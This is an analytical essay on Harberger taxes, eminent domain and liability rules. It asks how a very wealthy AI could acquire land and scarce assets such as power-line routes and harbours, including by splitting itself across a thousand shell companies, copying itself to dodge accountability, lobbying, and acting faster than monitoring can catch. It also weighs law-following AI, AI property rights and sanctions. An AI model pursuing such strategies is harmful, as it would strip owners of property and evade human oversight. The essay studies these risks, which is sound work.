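The last scheme replaces the court's valuation with the owner's and applies regardless of the taker's wealth. Posner and Weyl (2017), in *Property Is Only Another Name for Monopoly*, argue that an owner's power to refuse lets her hold out for too much and blocks useful sales. They would have everyone declare the value of what they own, pay a yearly tax on that value, and sell to anyone who offers that price. The economist Arnold Harberger had proposed such a tax in the 1960s to raise revenue. Posner and Weyl suggest a rate of 5 to 10 per cent for most assets.

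The tax discourages owners from declaring too much, and the forced sale discourages them from declaring too little. Let v be the lowest price the owner would accept, p the price she declares, t the tax rate, and q the chance that someone buys at that price within a year. Her expected gain is

q × (p − v) − t × p

Suppose the tax rate is 7 per cent a year and the yearly chance of a sale is also 7 per cent. If the owner has declared her true value, raising her declared price by $10,000 would add $700 to her tax whether or not anyone buys, and an average of $700 to her sale proceeds, so she has no reason to change it. For this reason *Radical Markets*, Posner and Weyl's later book, says owners will declare honestly when the tax rate equals the yearly chance that a higher-valuing user appears. At a lower rate they would overstate, and at a higher one they would have less reason to improve their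 property.

If the scheme covered all assets, including shares, a person with $100 billion would owe $7 billion a year at a tax rate of 7 per cent. Splitting the fortune among companies would not reduce the tax, because each company would have to declare its assets, and anyone could buy those it undervalued. He might still save tax by keeping valuable assets off the register, or by undervaluing something so expensive that hardly anyone else could buy it.

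But it would also let him buy any house in the country at its declared price. Suppose the owner in the earlier example declares $500,000, her true minimum, and pays $35,000 a year in tax. He values the house at $50 million, so he buys it. To be sure of keeping it, she would have to declare more than $50 million and pay over $3.5 million a year, which she could not afford because it is seven times her savings. He could, in effect, buy the power to refuse a sale by declaring $1 billion for his own house and paying $70 million a year, which is 0.07 per cent of his fortune.

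If she knew he was coming, she could do better by declaring $5 million. The tax would be $350,000, most of her savings, but she would make a huge profit if he bought. He could avoid paying so much by using an agent with no known connection to him, or by waiting until she could no longer afford the tax. If he was buying up a whole town, so that each house had a 30 per cent chance of a forced sale every year, only a 30 per cent tax would keep owners declaring their true values.

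A review of the book for the Cato Institute calls the proposal "horrific" because homeowners would have to sell to anyone who met their price. Posner and Weyl reply to this kind of objection that existing law already has many of the features people dislike, in less obvious forms. Eminent domain is an example, although not everyone can use it. They think the tax would be easiest to apply to internet domain names, radio frequencies and leases of natural resources, and admit that homes and personal belongings are more complicated.

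Calabresi and Melamed's doubts about self-declared prices, raised in note 38, apply to this scheme because anyone may buy at will. They warned that having to price everything one owns would be a burden, and not only a financial one. A person might find it distressing to price her grandmother's ring, and she would have to reconsider the price whenever a rich collector moved to town.

In an ordinary sale, the price usually leaves each side better off than the worst deal it would have accepted. A taking at the declared price would remove part of this benefit. Calabresi and Melamed wrote in the same note that this might not matter for efficiency, but that it would be a reason for scepticism if the benefits people get from ordinary sales tend to improve the distribution of wealth. An owner who honestly declares her minimum price is in the same position as one whom a court compensates exactly,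 because the taker keeps the whole gain in both cases.

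## How could an AI with enormous wealth use these rules?

An AI has no special power under take-and-pay rules. To use them to change who owns what, it would need all of the following:

- control of a great deal of money or property;
- a legal power to take, or a wrong for which courts award only damages;
- a price well below what it would gain;
- enough speed or reach to finish before courts and legislatures respond.

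No AI is known to have done this, and legal scholars have written far more about AIs that cannot pay for the harm they cause. The scenario is therefore mostly an inference from the economics of takings and from legal scholarship on how AIs might come to control property.

### Controlling assets without owning them

In the United States an AI is not a legal person, so it cannot hold title to a house or sign a deed for itself. Some states have put this in a statute. The Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids any governmental body to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI, plants, land or the weather. A Tennessee law of April 2026 excludes AI, software and machines from the definition of "person" throughout the state's code (FastDemocracy, *HB 849*). *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) counts at least four states with explicit bans.

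But an AI can control assets that somebody else owns, most simply by acting on the owner's instructions. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) discusses a user who tells an AI to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction does not specify which methods the AI may use, when it should ask permission, or whether it may delegate the work. A billionaire could give an AI an equally vague instruction to assemble land for a port. Legally, he would be the taker, but the AI would choose which houses to take, and he might not know about a particular family until they sued him.

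A company can give an AI more independence. In *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, Quinn (2026) describes an experimental shop that opened in San Francisco in April 2026, where an AI agent called Luna sets prices, chooses stock and hires staff. Existing law still requires people at some points, such as the human directors that Delaware corporations must have. According to Government Technology, Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, thinks people could use an AI agent to raise money or buy companies, but probably not to start a limited liability company.

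Patibanda-Sanchez wants to test a new kind of company, managed by an AI, that could own and sell property at the AI's direction (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026, *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*). John Nay runs Norm Ai, the firm leading the project, so he has an interest in its success. Under the draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware House of Representatives, 2026), such a company could have any lawful purpose except banking and could last indefinitely, though the test programme would end after 30 months. The company would have a single owner, either a person or an ordinary Delaware business, and could not own another AI-run company.

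Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that the company could sue at the AI's direction, but the draft lets only the owner sue to enforce the company's rights. If that provision stays in the draft, the AI probably could not start a case to condemn land unless a human or another company agreed.

As of 19 November 2026, nobody had introduced the bill in Delaware's legislature. Argentina may move first. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026) reports that in May President Javier Milei sent the Senate a bill that would create a category of AI-operated businesses.

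An AI might also end up with no owner. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) describes a hypothetical automated newsletter that collects subscriptions and pays its own bills. It would carry on even if the record of who owns it disappeared. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) discusses an AI that earns enough to pay for its servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies.

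An ownerless AI could spend money that it controls through a password, but it would struggle to take land, since a deed needs a buyer who can legally hold title. Its wealth would also attract people who wanted to capture it. Fagan proposes that when nobody can trace an AI's owner and it runs on a commercial cloud service, the first party to gain decrypted access and take custody should own it. He would add a public bounty where capture costs more than the AI is worth, though an AI with $100 billion would attract captors without one.

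The most realistic version of the scenario is an AI that directs a fortune belonging to a person or company, because a rich person could let an AI manage their money today.

### Finding a way to take

An AI cannot have the power to take property unless its owner or company has that power. It could use eminent domain only if it worked for a government or ran a business with delegated power, such as a gas pipeline. The Delaware draft does not bar AI-run companies from the pipeline business, but such a company would need the same approvals as other pipeline developers to get the power. An AI with a large budget could also buy a utility, although regulators usually have to approve such purchases. Or it could become a customer whose demand leads a utility to take land, as data centers have in Georgia.

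Some methods need no official approval. An AI could buy a small share of a family's land and have its owner ask a court for a sale. It could copy books and wait for the authors to sue, or build something that darkens a neighbour's windows and hope a judge will award only damages.

Rich people and companies can already use all of these, and companies have used most of them. An AI would mainly be better at finding opportunities. Suppose that one property in a thousand is worth $100,000 more to a taker than a court would charge for it. If an expert charges $500 to check each property, finding one costs $500,000 on average, which is more than the taker would gain. If an AI can do each check for $1, finding one costs $1,000. It would then become profitable to find and exploit errors in court-set prices that are too expensive to look for now, at least where the law allows the taking.

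### Would an AI mind paying?

In the logarithmic model, a man with $100 billion hardly notices a price of $400,000 because each extra dollar is worth less to him than the one before. Money may not lose its value to an AI in this way. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that AIs need money, energy and computing power whatever their goals, and that they cannot run without computing power. If an AI could always turn more money into more progress towards its goal, its last dollar might be as useful to it as its first.

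Suppose each dollar buys such an AI k units of progress and a certain house would add g units. It gains by taking the house at the court-set price only if

g > k × 400,000

This condition does not depend on the AI's wealth, so the AI would be no more willing to take the house with $100 billion than with $1 million. In this respect the AI would resemble a company that takes property only for profit, and a court-set price would deter it much better than it deters a billionaire who wants a view.

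A court-set price would hardly restrain an AI with a limited goal, such as finishing one observatory by a certain date. Once it had enough money for the observatory, it could spend any amount of the surplus on a plot that stood in the way, because it would have no other use for the money. The price would also be too low to matter if a plot were worth far more to the AI than to anyone else. If a site beside a substation would let the AI open a data center a year early and gain $50 million, it would take the site for $400,000 whether or not its goal was limited.

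Nobody knows which kind of goal a very rich AI would have. Arbel and colleagues point out that an AI's goals come from its training, its instructions and its surroundings, and that no human fully controls or observes how these combine.

They expect a capable AI to avoid causing harm if the penalty would set back its goal more than the harm would advance it. By the same reasoning, it would cause the harm whenever the penalty was smaller than the gain. People are not always so consistent. Mark Zuckerberg could easily have afforded to continue his lawsuits over family land in Hawaii, but he dropped them after protests. Protests would stop an AI only if the bad publicity interfered with its goal or embarrassed its owner into stopping it.

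### The AI that can pay and the AI that cannot

Most writing on AI liability is about AIs, or AI-run companies, that could not pay for the harm they do. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) gives the abstract of a paper by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank. Zucca worries that because AI entities cost almost nothing to create, their owners can divide an activity among many entities that each have very little capital. Many of these entities may also run on the same model, so one defect could make them all cause harm at once.

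A lack of capital can lead a company to skip worthwhile precautions. For example, an AI-run delivery company might have a 1 per cent chance each year of causing an accident that does $10 million of harm, which a $50,000 safety system would prevent. The expected harm is $100,000 a year, so the system is worth buying. A company with plenty of money would buy it because it would otherwise expect to pay that $100,000. A company with only $1 million could lose no more than that, so its expected loss would be $10,000 a year and it would not buy the system.

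The usual remedies are to make the company hold more capital or buy insurance, or to let victims sue the people behind it. Delaware's draft requires the owner to keep the company adequately capitalised, and an owner that fails to do so can be liable for the company's debts. Zucca argues that capital requirements for each entity become ineffective when owners can cheaply split an activity among several entities.

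These remedies do little about an AI that can pay. Suppose a company with $100 billion expects to gain $50 million from a project that is certain to do $10 million of harm. If a court would value the harm at $6 million, the company will pay that amount and go ahead. It already meets any capital requirement, and its owner has no unpaid debts to cover. The victims are still $4 million short and receive no share of the gain. Raising the court's valuation or giving the victims a right to refuse would make a difference, but forcing the company to hold another $10 billion would not.

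The two problems can also occur together. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with imaginary twins who don't care which of them gets what she wants. One twin could give the other everything she owned before a court ordered her to pay for a wrong, leaving nothing to collect. An AI that controlled many companies could likewise keep its fortune in one, use that company wherever it wanted secure title to land, and use poorly funded ones to do harm that it did not intend to pay for. Courts can undo transfers made to cheat creditors, but only if somebody finds out that the companies are connected.

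### How much would $100 billion take?

$100 billion would pay for 250,000 homes at $400,000 each. The US Census Bureau estimated that the country had about 147 million homes in mid-2024, so this is about one home in every 590. The table compares this purchase with some smaller targets, using prices from earlier examples. The power line price is based on paying for a whole house on every parcel, which is more than an easement would normally cost.

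| What the AI pays for | Price of each | Total cost | Compared with $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land for a power line across 300 parcels | $400,000 | $120 million | 0.12% |
| A town of 1,000 homes | $330,000 | $330 million | 0.33% |
| The 482,460 works in the Anthropic settlement | about $3,100 | $1.5 billion | 1.5% |
| 250,000 homes | $400,000 | $100 billion | 100% |
| Every home in the United States | $400,000 | $59 trillion | 590 times as much |

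An AI with $100 billion could buy only a small fraction of American homes, even if the law let anyone take any home at a court-set price. It would need nearly $6 trillion to own 10 per cent of them. If it spent the whole $100 billion on homes, it would have no money left to maintain them or pay tax on them.

The danger is greater with assets that are scarce or essential to other people. The AI could use about a tenth of one per cent of its fortune to pay for a strip of land that might be the only practical route between a power plant and a city. The same might be true of the land around a harbour, or the last large site near a substation. The market price of such land usually reflects its value for houses or farming, not its value to somebody who controls the whole strip.

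Once a company had acquired the strip, a property rule would protect its ownership against most of its neighbours. It could refuse to let a rival's cables cross, or charge as much as the rival could pay. So a rule meant to defeat holdouts could create a much more powerful holdout if the taker could use the land as it liked.

### What would an AI do faster or more cheaply?

Very rich people can already hire hundreds of lawyers, set up companies to hide their purchases and wait years for the right moment. An AI might do some of this cheaply enough to make it worth doing against ordinary owners.

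The effect of cheaper legal work is hard to predict because owners would benefit too. In the earlier example, an owner gave up a claim to an extra $30,000 because a trial would have cost her $40,000. If an AI lawyer cut that cost to $10,000, she could go to trial and end up $20,000 better off than by settling. If all 1,000 owners in the town did the same, the taker would have to pay the $30 million it had hoped to save. Cheap legal work therefore helps a rich AI most when owners have worse tools or when courts are too busy to hear all their cases.

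Speed matters less for land than for things that exist as data. An AI could draft its claims quickly, but it would still have to wait for hearings, and builders would still need months to put up a tower. Anthropic, by contrast, had copied more than seven million books years before any author sued. Kolt warns that the usual ways of controlling an agent, such as monitoring and punishing it, might not work on AIs that act at superhuman speed and scale and make decisions that people cannot interpret. These controls seem most likely to fail where an AI can finish a taking before the holder notices.

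Coordination may change the most. A human who wants to secretly buy a town needs many agents and has to trust them all. As Arbel and colleagues describe, AIs can copy themselves, split up, merge and disappear, and it may be unclear whether a group of them is one actor or many. Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, reports two researchers' warning that AI-run companies could clone themselves to avoid accountability.

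An AI that could pay might still use many companies to conceal its role. If 1,000 seemingly unconnected companies each took or bought one house, the owners and the court might not realise that a single actor was acquiring the town. Owners would not know to ask for more, and officials would see no reason to worry about where the displaced families would live. Using many companies would also defeat any attempt to make the price rise with the taker's wealth.

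Delaware's draft would make this harder but not impossible. Every AI-run company would have to include "AIC" or a similar label in its name and identify its owner in a public filing, and a committee would have to approve each one during the test. But the owner could be an ordinary Delaware company, so one person could set up a different company to own each AIC. The filings would then list many owners, and the committee would have to check who owned those companies to find the person behind them.

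Patience gives an AI little advantage over companies, which can also outlast the people they deal with. However, an AI might be better at sticking to a plan for 40 years, because human managers retire or lose interest. This would help it most with family land, where it could make an offer to each new heir.

### Where the plan would fail

The AI is most likely to fail because it has no legal power to take. If it controlled $100 billion but had no utility, cooperative city or co-owned land to exploit, it could still buy a great deal, but only from people it persuaded to sell.

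Breaking the law on purpose would risk injunctions and criminal penalties. These rely partly on prison, and a court cannot imprison software. But the court can punish the people who gave the AI its instructions, and order its owner, its bank or the company that hosts it to stop helping.

It can be hard to show that anyone intended a wrong when an AI chose the method. Delaware's draft deals with this by presuming that an AI intended everything it did and any consequences that an ordinarily careful person could have foreseen. An owner who used the company to wilfully break the law would lose protection from its debts, but this would matter little if the company could pay them. A court could also dissolve the company for unlawful activities, which is a more serious threat. Applicants to the test programme would also have to swear that they could shut the AI down.

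If an AI had no owner, a court might act against its assets. Leibo and colleagues compare such an AI to a ship whose owner is abroad or hidden behind other companies. Maritime courts can seize the ship itself and sell it to pay a claim. They suggest a court could likewise seize an AI's operating capital or "arrest" its software. This would work better against a rich AI than a poor one, because the rich one would have something to lose. But it would work only if the court could reach the money and copies of the AI elsewhere could not carry on without that money.

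Legislatures could also change the rules. Bans on legal personhood like Utah's would not prevent the scenario, because they do not stop an AI from managing property that belongs to a human-owned company. An Ohio bill, as introduced in 2025, would go further by barring AIs from leading a business as well as from owning property (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). Hoel and Aguirre, who fear that machine-only corporations would gradually disempower people, recommend keeping AI systems under human control and registering them. Even these measures would not affect a billionaire who followed an AI's advice.

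Politicians may respond before any such taking occurs. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that House Oversight Committee chair James Comer wrote to Delaware's governor in October to demand documents about the proposal. States took longer to respond to eminent domain for private developers, and most acted only after *Kelo*. But an AI with $100 billion could pay lobbyists to keep any new limits weak.

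If an AI gained control of a harbour or a power line's route, the government could use a take-and-pay rule against it, as Hawaii did against its large landowners. The AI's company would receive the market value, so it would be about as rich as before, but it could not refuse to sell.

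## Would an AI that obeys the law or owns property hold back

Courts, owners and legislatures restrain a taker from outside, while two proposals would change how an AI itself treats other people's property. Some legal scholars want developers to build AI agents that refuse to break the law. Others want to let AIs own property, make contracts and sue, so that they would have a lot to lose if the legal system broke down. Both groups worry mainly about crime by AI agents and violent conflict between AIs and people. A rich AI that takes houses and pays for them is a milder danger, but these proposals do less to prevent it.

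### Holmes's "bad man"

In *The Path of the Law* (1897), the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes advised students to look at the law like a "bad man" who cares only about what will happen to him if he breaks it. Holmes did not admire the bad man, but he thought the exercise would stop lawyers from confusing legal duties with moral ones.

Holmes used take-and-pay rules as an example. A mill owner who floods a neighbour's land under a Mill Act must pay its fair value, and so must anyone who takes land by eminent domain. Someone who wrongfully takes goods that he can no longer return must also pay their fair value, and no more. Holmes asked what difference it makes, criminal law aside, to call one taking right and another wrong. He likewise thought that a duty to keep a promise meant only that a person who broke it would have to pay damages.

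So a bad man already treats a property rule that courts enforce only with compensation as a liability rule. The English legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart objected in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that theories of this kind leave out people who accept the law as a guide to conduct, an attitude he called the "internal point of view". These people treat rules as reasons to act and criticise those who break them, even if they don't think every rule is morally good. When Steenberg Homes wanted to haul a mobile home across the Jacques' field, a bad man would have compared the likely penalty with the cost of clearing the road. Someone with the internal point of view would have stayed off the field once Harvey Jacque said no.

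In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents should act as if they had Hart's attitude, whatever is going on inside them. Such an agent would refuse illegal orders and would not use illegal means to carry out legal ones. They fear the alternative, an "AI henchman" that is loyal to its user and breaks the law whenever it expects the user to gain. A henchman would still avoid many crimes and torts (civil wrongs such as trespass and negligence), but only because its user might get caught.

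A very rich taker that always pays is not quite a henchman. O'Keefe and colleagues cite the legal scholar David Luban, who distinguishes Holmes's bad man from a "very bad man" who breaks a contract, refuses to pay and obstructs collection. They think henchmen are closer to the very bad man. An AI that trespasses, admits it and pays the same day is only a bad man in Holmes's sense, and its victims may find it much easier to deal with than most defendants.

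### Does paying damages count as obeying?

Designing an AI to follow the law would restrain it only where a property rule protects what it wants, and often none does. An AI that ran a utility could lawfully take land for a power line, and one that worked for a co-owner could lawfully ask a court to sell a family's land.

Even there, the result depends on how the AI works out what the law requires. O'Keefe and colleagues consider, as one option, having the AI predict how a court would decide. But courts decide both whether someone broke the law and what to do about it. In *Cooper v Ludgate House*, the judge held that an office tower infringed two households' rights to light, then let the tower stand and awarded £850,000. An AI planning a similar tower would need the neighbours' consent if it asked whether a court would find an infringement, but if it asked only what the court would order,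 it would budget £850,000 and build without their consent.

O'Keefe and colleagues would not let an AI's predictions depend on bribing a judge or hiding evidence. It is harder to say whether an AI may count on judges' reluctance to order finished buildings demolished, since it could then get around the neighbours' rights by building quickly.

Contracts raise the same problem. Suppose an AI has agreed to sell a laboratory computing time for $1 million, and the laboratory expects to get $1.5 million of value from it. Another buyer then offers $3 million. The AI could break the first contract, pay the laboratory the $500,000 it would have gained, and keep $2.5 million instead of $1 million. Economists call this an "efficient breach" because the AI is better off and the laboratory is no worse off, if the court measures its loss correctly. A bad man would break the contract. Doing so counts as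 breaking the law if a contract creates a duty to perform, but not if it creates a choice between performing and paying. Legal scholars have long disputed which of these a contract creates.

O'Keefe and colleagues leave much of this open. They list "basic tort law" among the most important rules, along with central parts of criminal and constitutional law, which suggests that an AI should not trespass and then just pay damages. But they are unsure which other laws an AI should have to follow and how strictly, and they accept that it might sometimes do something that may be illegal. They also suggest letting people cancel disadvantageous contracts that an AI henchman has induced them to sign. That would help someone tricked into selling her house, but it does not settle when an AI may break its own contracts.

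More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) treats civil wrongs mainly as a question of who should pay for harm an AI does. Some participants thought courts could adapt the rules that make employers liable for their employees' wrongs. Others doubted this would change much, because insurers would pay the claims, and insurance against cyberattacks does not seem to have made companies much more secure. The proceedings do not discuss deliberate breach of contract.

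They do raise the question of whether an AI should follow the words of a law or its purpose, which matters for takings. An AI that followed only the words of Georgia's 2006 reform could use the reform's exception for utilities to get land for a data center's power line. An AI that also considered the reform's purpose might hesitate, though lawyers could reasonably disagree about what the purpose was.

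O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, points out that, strictly speaking, an AI can't break the law at present, because the law imposes duties on persons and an AI is not one. A court could ask whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law, but that test is hard to apply when no human could have done it. O'Keefe would rather give AIs duties of their own, though not necessarily rights. He thinks courts may also need rules for when to treat several copies of an AI as one actor. Such rules would matter if a thousand copies each acquired one house in the same town.

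O'Keefe and colleagues think the case for requiring AIs to follow the law is strongest when the AIs replace officials or otherwise exercise government power. A utility's AI that chose whose land to condemn would arguably qualify, because the state gives the utility its power to take land. O'Keefe and colleagues are less sure what to require of other private AIs, such as one that manages a billionaire's property.

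### Trade instead of war

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, begin with an AI that has different goals from people, can plan strategically and is powerful enough to be dangerous. Its owner may now switch it off or reprogram it at will. They argue that threatening such an AI with punishment would achieve little, because it already expects an outcome as bad as any punishment. They illustrate the conflict between the AI and people with a table of made-up payoffs.

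| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans leave the AI alone** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If the other side is peaceful, attacking brings 5,000 instead of 3,000, and if the other side attacks, fighting back brings 1,000 instead of nothing. So both attack and end up with 1,000 each instead of the 3,000 each they could have had.

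A contract not to fight would not help, because nobody could enforce it after a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein instead propose making small deals enforceable, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing power. In their model, a completed deal is worth 3 to each side. Without a court, a buyer who takes the goods and refuses to pay gets 5. If the seller can sue, that buyer pays the price plus some legal costs and ends up with 2. Both sides therefore prefer to honor the deal, and after 1,667 deals each has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could have won by attacking.

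This calculation leaves out impatience. Salib and Goldstein say that allowing for it would generally just mean that more deals were needed, but if the AI is impatient enough, no number of deals will do. If each deal is worth a fraction d of the one before it, an endless series of deals is worth 3 ÷ (1 − d), which exceeds 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. An AI that discounted each successive deal by 0.1 per cent would value the whole series at 3,000 and would rather attack. This may not matter if the two sides make thousands of deals a day, but it shows that the chance to trade isn't enough unless the deals are frequent or valuable.

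Trade also does not guarantee peace. If either side expects the other to attack, its best response is still to attack first. Salib and Goldstein therefore want to grant AIs rights before any AI is a serious threat, to show that people intend to cooperate.

Salib and Goldstein attach several other conditions. People must still have something to sell, which could be true even if AIs were better at every job, because an AI might earn more by doing research and paying people to maintain its servers. The AI must also not be so powerful that it could win a war while losing almost nothing. Salib and Goldstein would give AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue for harm, but not to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep all their affairs private. They suggest the law might also forbid AIs to buy weapons or political influence.

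In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi makes a related argument that does not depend on human labour. He asks why the other 49 American states don't seize Alaska, whose private and state wealth he puts at roughly $1 trillion. They could change the Constitution and would easily win a war. He thinks the main reason is that everyone else would then wonder who was next and stop investing, and the economy would collapse. AIs that owned property would have the same reason to leave people's property alone, even after people had become economically useless. Assadi adds that companies would have a stronger incentive to build well-behaved AIs if they had to rely on the AIs to hand over some of their wages.

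This argument depends on there being many AIs that cannot coordinate perfectly, and it works best if they join the economy gradually. A single AI that suddenly overtook everyone else would not have to worry about becoming the next target. Assadi puts the chance of an explosive, software-driven leap in AI ability at 5 to 10 per cent.

### A taker that pays

Both arguments are about stopping AIs from seizing property by force. A take-and-pay rule gives an AI a legal way to get that property, so using the rule does not threaten the legal system.

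In Salib and Goldstein's model, cheating on a deal is unprofitable because the court makes the buyer pay the agreed price, but a taking has no agreed price. Suppose an AI can make $600,000 from a house whose owner would sell for $500,000. If it buys the house for $550,000, it gains $50,000. If it takes the house at a court-set price of $400,000 and spends $40,000 on lawyers, it gains $160,000. An AI that could do either would take the house, however much it valued peaceful trade. Salib and Goldstein explain why an AI might prefer courts to war, but such an AI may still use the courts to get property for less than the owner would accept.

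Assadi's argument is also weaker when the taker pays. If AIs seized a thousand homes without paying, every owner would have reason to panic. But if they paid $330,000 for each, as in the earlier example of a town, other owners would learn only that they might someday have to accept market value. American owners already face that risk under eminent domain, and they still invest. One of Assadi's historical examples supports this point. He thinks the United States hurt its own interests by breaking its treaties and expelling the Cherokee, but says Thomas Jefferson's earlier policy, which aimed to get most Native American land by persuading people to farm instead of hunt, worked well for many tribes. An economy can evidently survive very large transfers of land if they happen gradually and within accepted rules.

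A rich AI would have some reason to oppose a rule that let anyone take anything, because others could take its own property, such as land beside a substation. It would not have that reason to oppose a rule that let it take property but did not let its rivals do the same.

### When the AI has more to lose

Owning property solves one problem, because a court can't fine an AI that owns nothing. But once the AI can pay, more wealth may make a fixed fine less effective, as in the earlier logarithmic example. Even an AI that never ran out of uses for money would break the law if it expected to gain more than the fine.

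Salib and Goldstein recognise part of this problem. They write that the usual penalty, based on the harm done, "will not work" when an AI breaks a rule meant to keep it from becoming too powerful, because a violation such as buying a stock of weapons may harm nobody at first. They would base the penalty on how much closer the violation brought the AI to a position where nobody could control it. If the same approach were applied to land, a court would charge an AI for the advantage of controlling a harbour or the route of a power line, not for the market value of the fields it trespassed on. A court would find that advantage hard to estimate, and Salib and Goldstein do not propose such a charge for lawful takings.

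They also suggest barring AIs that break the law from certain transactions, as a state might disbar a dishonest lawyer. A ban has an advantage over a fine because it costs a richer AI more. The table assumes an AI earns 5 per cent a year on its wealth, and that a ban stops it earning anything for a week.

| Wealth | $1 million fine as a share of wealth | Cost of a one-week ban |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 100% | about $960 |
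| $100 million | 1% | about $96,000 |
| $100 billion | 0.001% | about $96 million |

The ban costs each AI about a thousandth of its wealth, and the court doesn't have to know how rich any of them is. In practice, though, an AI would still collect rent on property it already owned, so a ban on new deals would hurt an active trader more than a landlord.

### Could rich AIs change the law instead?

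An AI that respected property rights could still try to change them. Critics of AI property rights have argued in online discussions that AIs could raise taxes until people could no longer afford to keep their land. One critic worries about how he would pay a tax on the land under his flat when that land could hold several hundred racks of servers.

Suppose a woman earns $60,000 a year and lives on land that could bring in $100,000 a year as a site for servers. If investors expect a return of 5 per cent, the land is worth $2 million. A tax of $90,000 a year would force her to move. It would also leave a buyer with only $10,000 a year, so she could sell the land for no more than $200,000. If the government had taken the land by eminent domain, she would have received $2 million. But courts generally do not treat a tax as a taking, so she would lose nine-tenths of the land's value without compensation.

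Defenders reply that any group of AIs that supported such a tax might be the next to suffer from one. Assadi makes the same argument about outright seizure. Defenders also point out that rich and powerful majorities tolerate small communities like the Amish. And they expect people who own shares to grow richer along with the AI economy, whether or not they work, and so to be able to pay the tax.

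Critics answer that people have more reasons for restraint than AIs would. Young voters could gain by confiscating the savings of the old, but they love their parents, expect to be old themselves and would find it hard to organise. Only the difficulty of organising clearly applies to AIs, and very capable AIs might overcome it. Share ownership also doesn't help people without savings. A reader's comment under Dwarkesh's *Give AIs a stake in the future* adds that AIs could persuade people to give up control even if people kept their influence over the state.

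The defenders' reply is strongest against a tax that would ruin the economy, and weaker against one that hits only homes on land AIs want. Few AIs would live in houses, so few would fear being taxed next. Much depends on whether AIs can vote or spend money on politics. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on whether AIs should vote. They note that foreign companies and non-citizens own much property in the United States but cannot vote in federal elections, and that governments rarely tax them so heavily that their rights become worthless, because trade with them is valuable. But an AI without a vote could still pay for lobbying unless the law forbade it. Designing it to follow the law would not prevent this, because asking a legislature for a new tax is legal.

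### Sanctions that are not prices

A company can't go to prison, so criminal liability, the seemingly obvious alternative to damages, often results in just another payment. In 2020 the California utility PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter after its equipment started a wildfire. Its fine was about $3.5 million, compared with the $13.5 billion it had agreed to pay victims of that fire and several others. It kept supplying electricity because millions of customers needed it.

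A conviction can do much more damage when it takes away a company's permission to operate. After a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice in 2002, the firm had to stop auditing public companies and soon collapsed. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, too late to save the firm. Money could not have bought back its clients, but the collapse also put many employees who had done nothing wrong out of work.

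O'Keefe and colleagues compare law-following AI to rules that disqualify people who break the law from running companies or holding certain government jobs. These rules are meant to keep untrustworthy people out of positions where they could do harm, so an offender can't avoid them by paying. By the same logic, a regulator could require proof that an AI follows the law before it operates, and withdraw permission if it stops. O'Keefe and colleagues also cite a suggestion by Samir Chopra and Laurence White that the law could disable an AI, ban it from profitable work for a time or confiscate its assets.

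Some of these sanctions could work without a court. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that government AIs might refuse to deal with any agent that could not prove it followed the law, and that manufacturers could design AI chips that would not run uncertified agents. An injunction is less reliable against a henchman, because the henchman would look for ways to help its user without putting the user at risk of contempt of court.

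Losing permission to operate would deter a rich AI only if it could not easily start again. If its owner could move the money to a new company and run a copy of the same AI, the ban would cost little more than the registration fee. To prevent this, regulators would have to ban the owner and every copy. They may also hesitate to shut down a company that people depend on, such as PG&E or an AI that already controlled a region's power lines.

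All these sanctions punish lawbreaking, so they do not apply to an AI that takes property under a lawful power. But a legislature could withhold that power in advance. Delaware's draft bill already bars AI-run companies from banking, and it could also bar them from using eminent domain. An AI-run company that wanted a family's house would then have to make an offer, and the family could turn it down.
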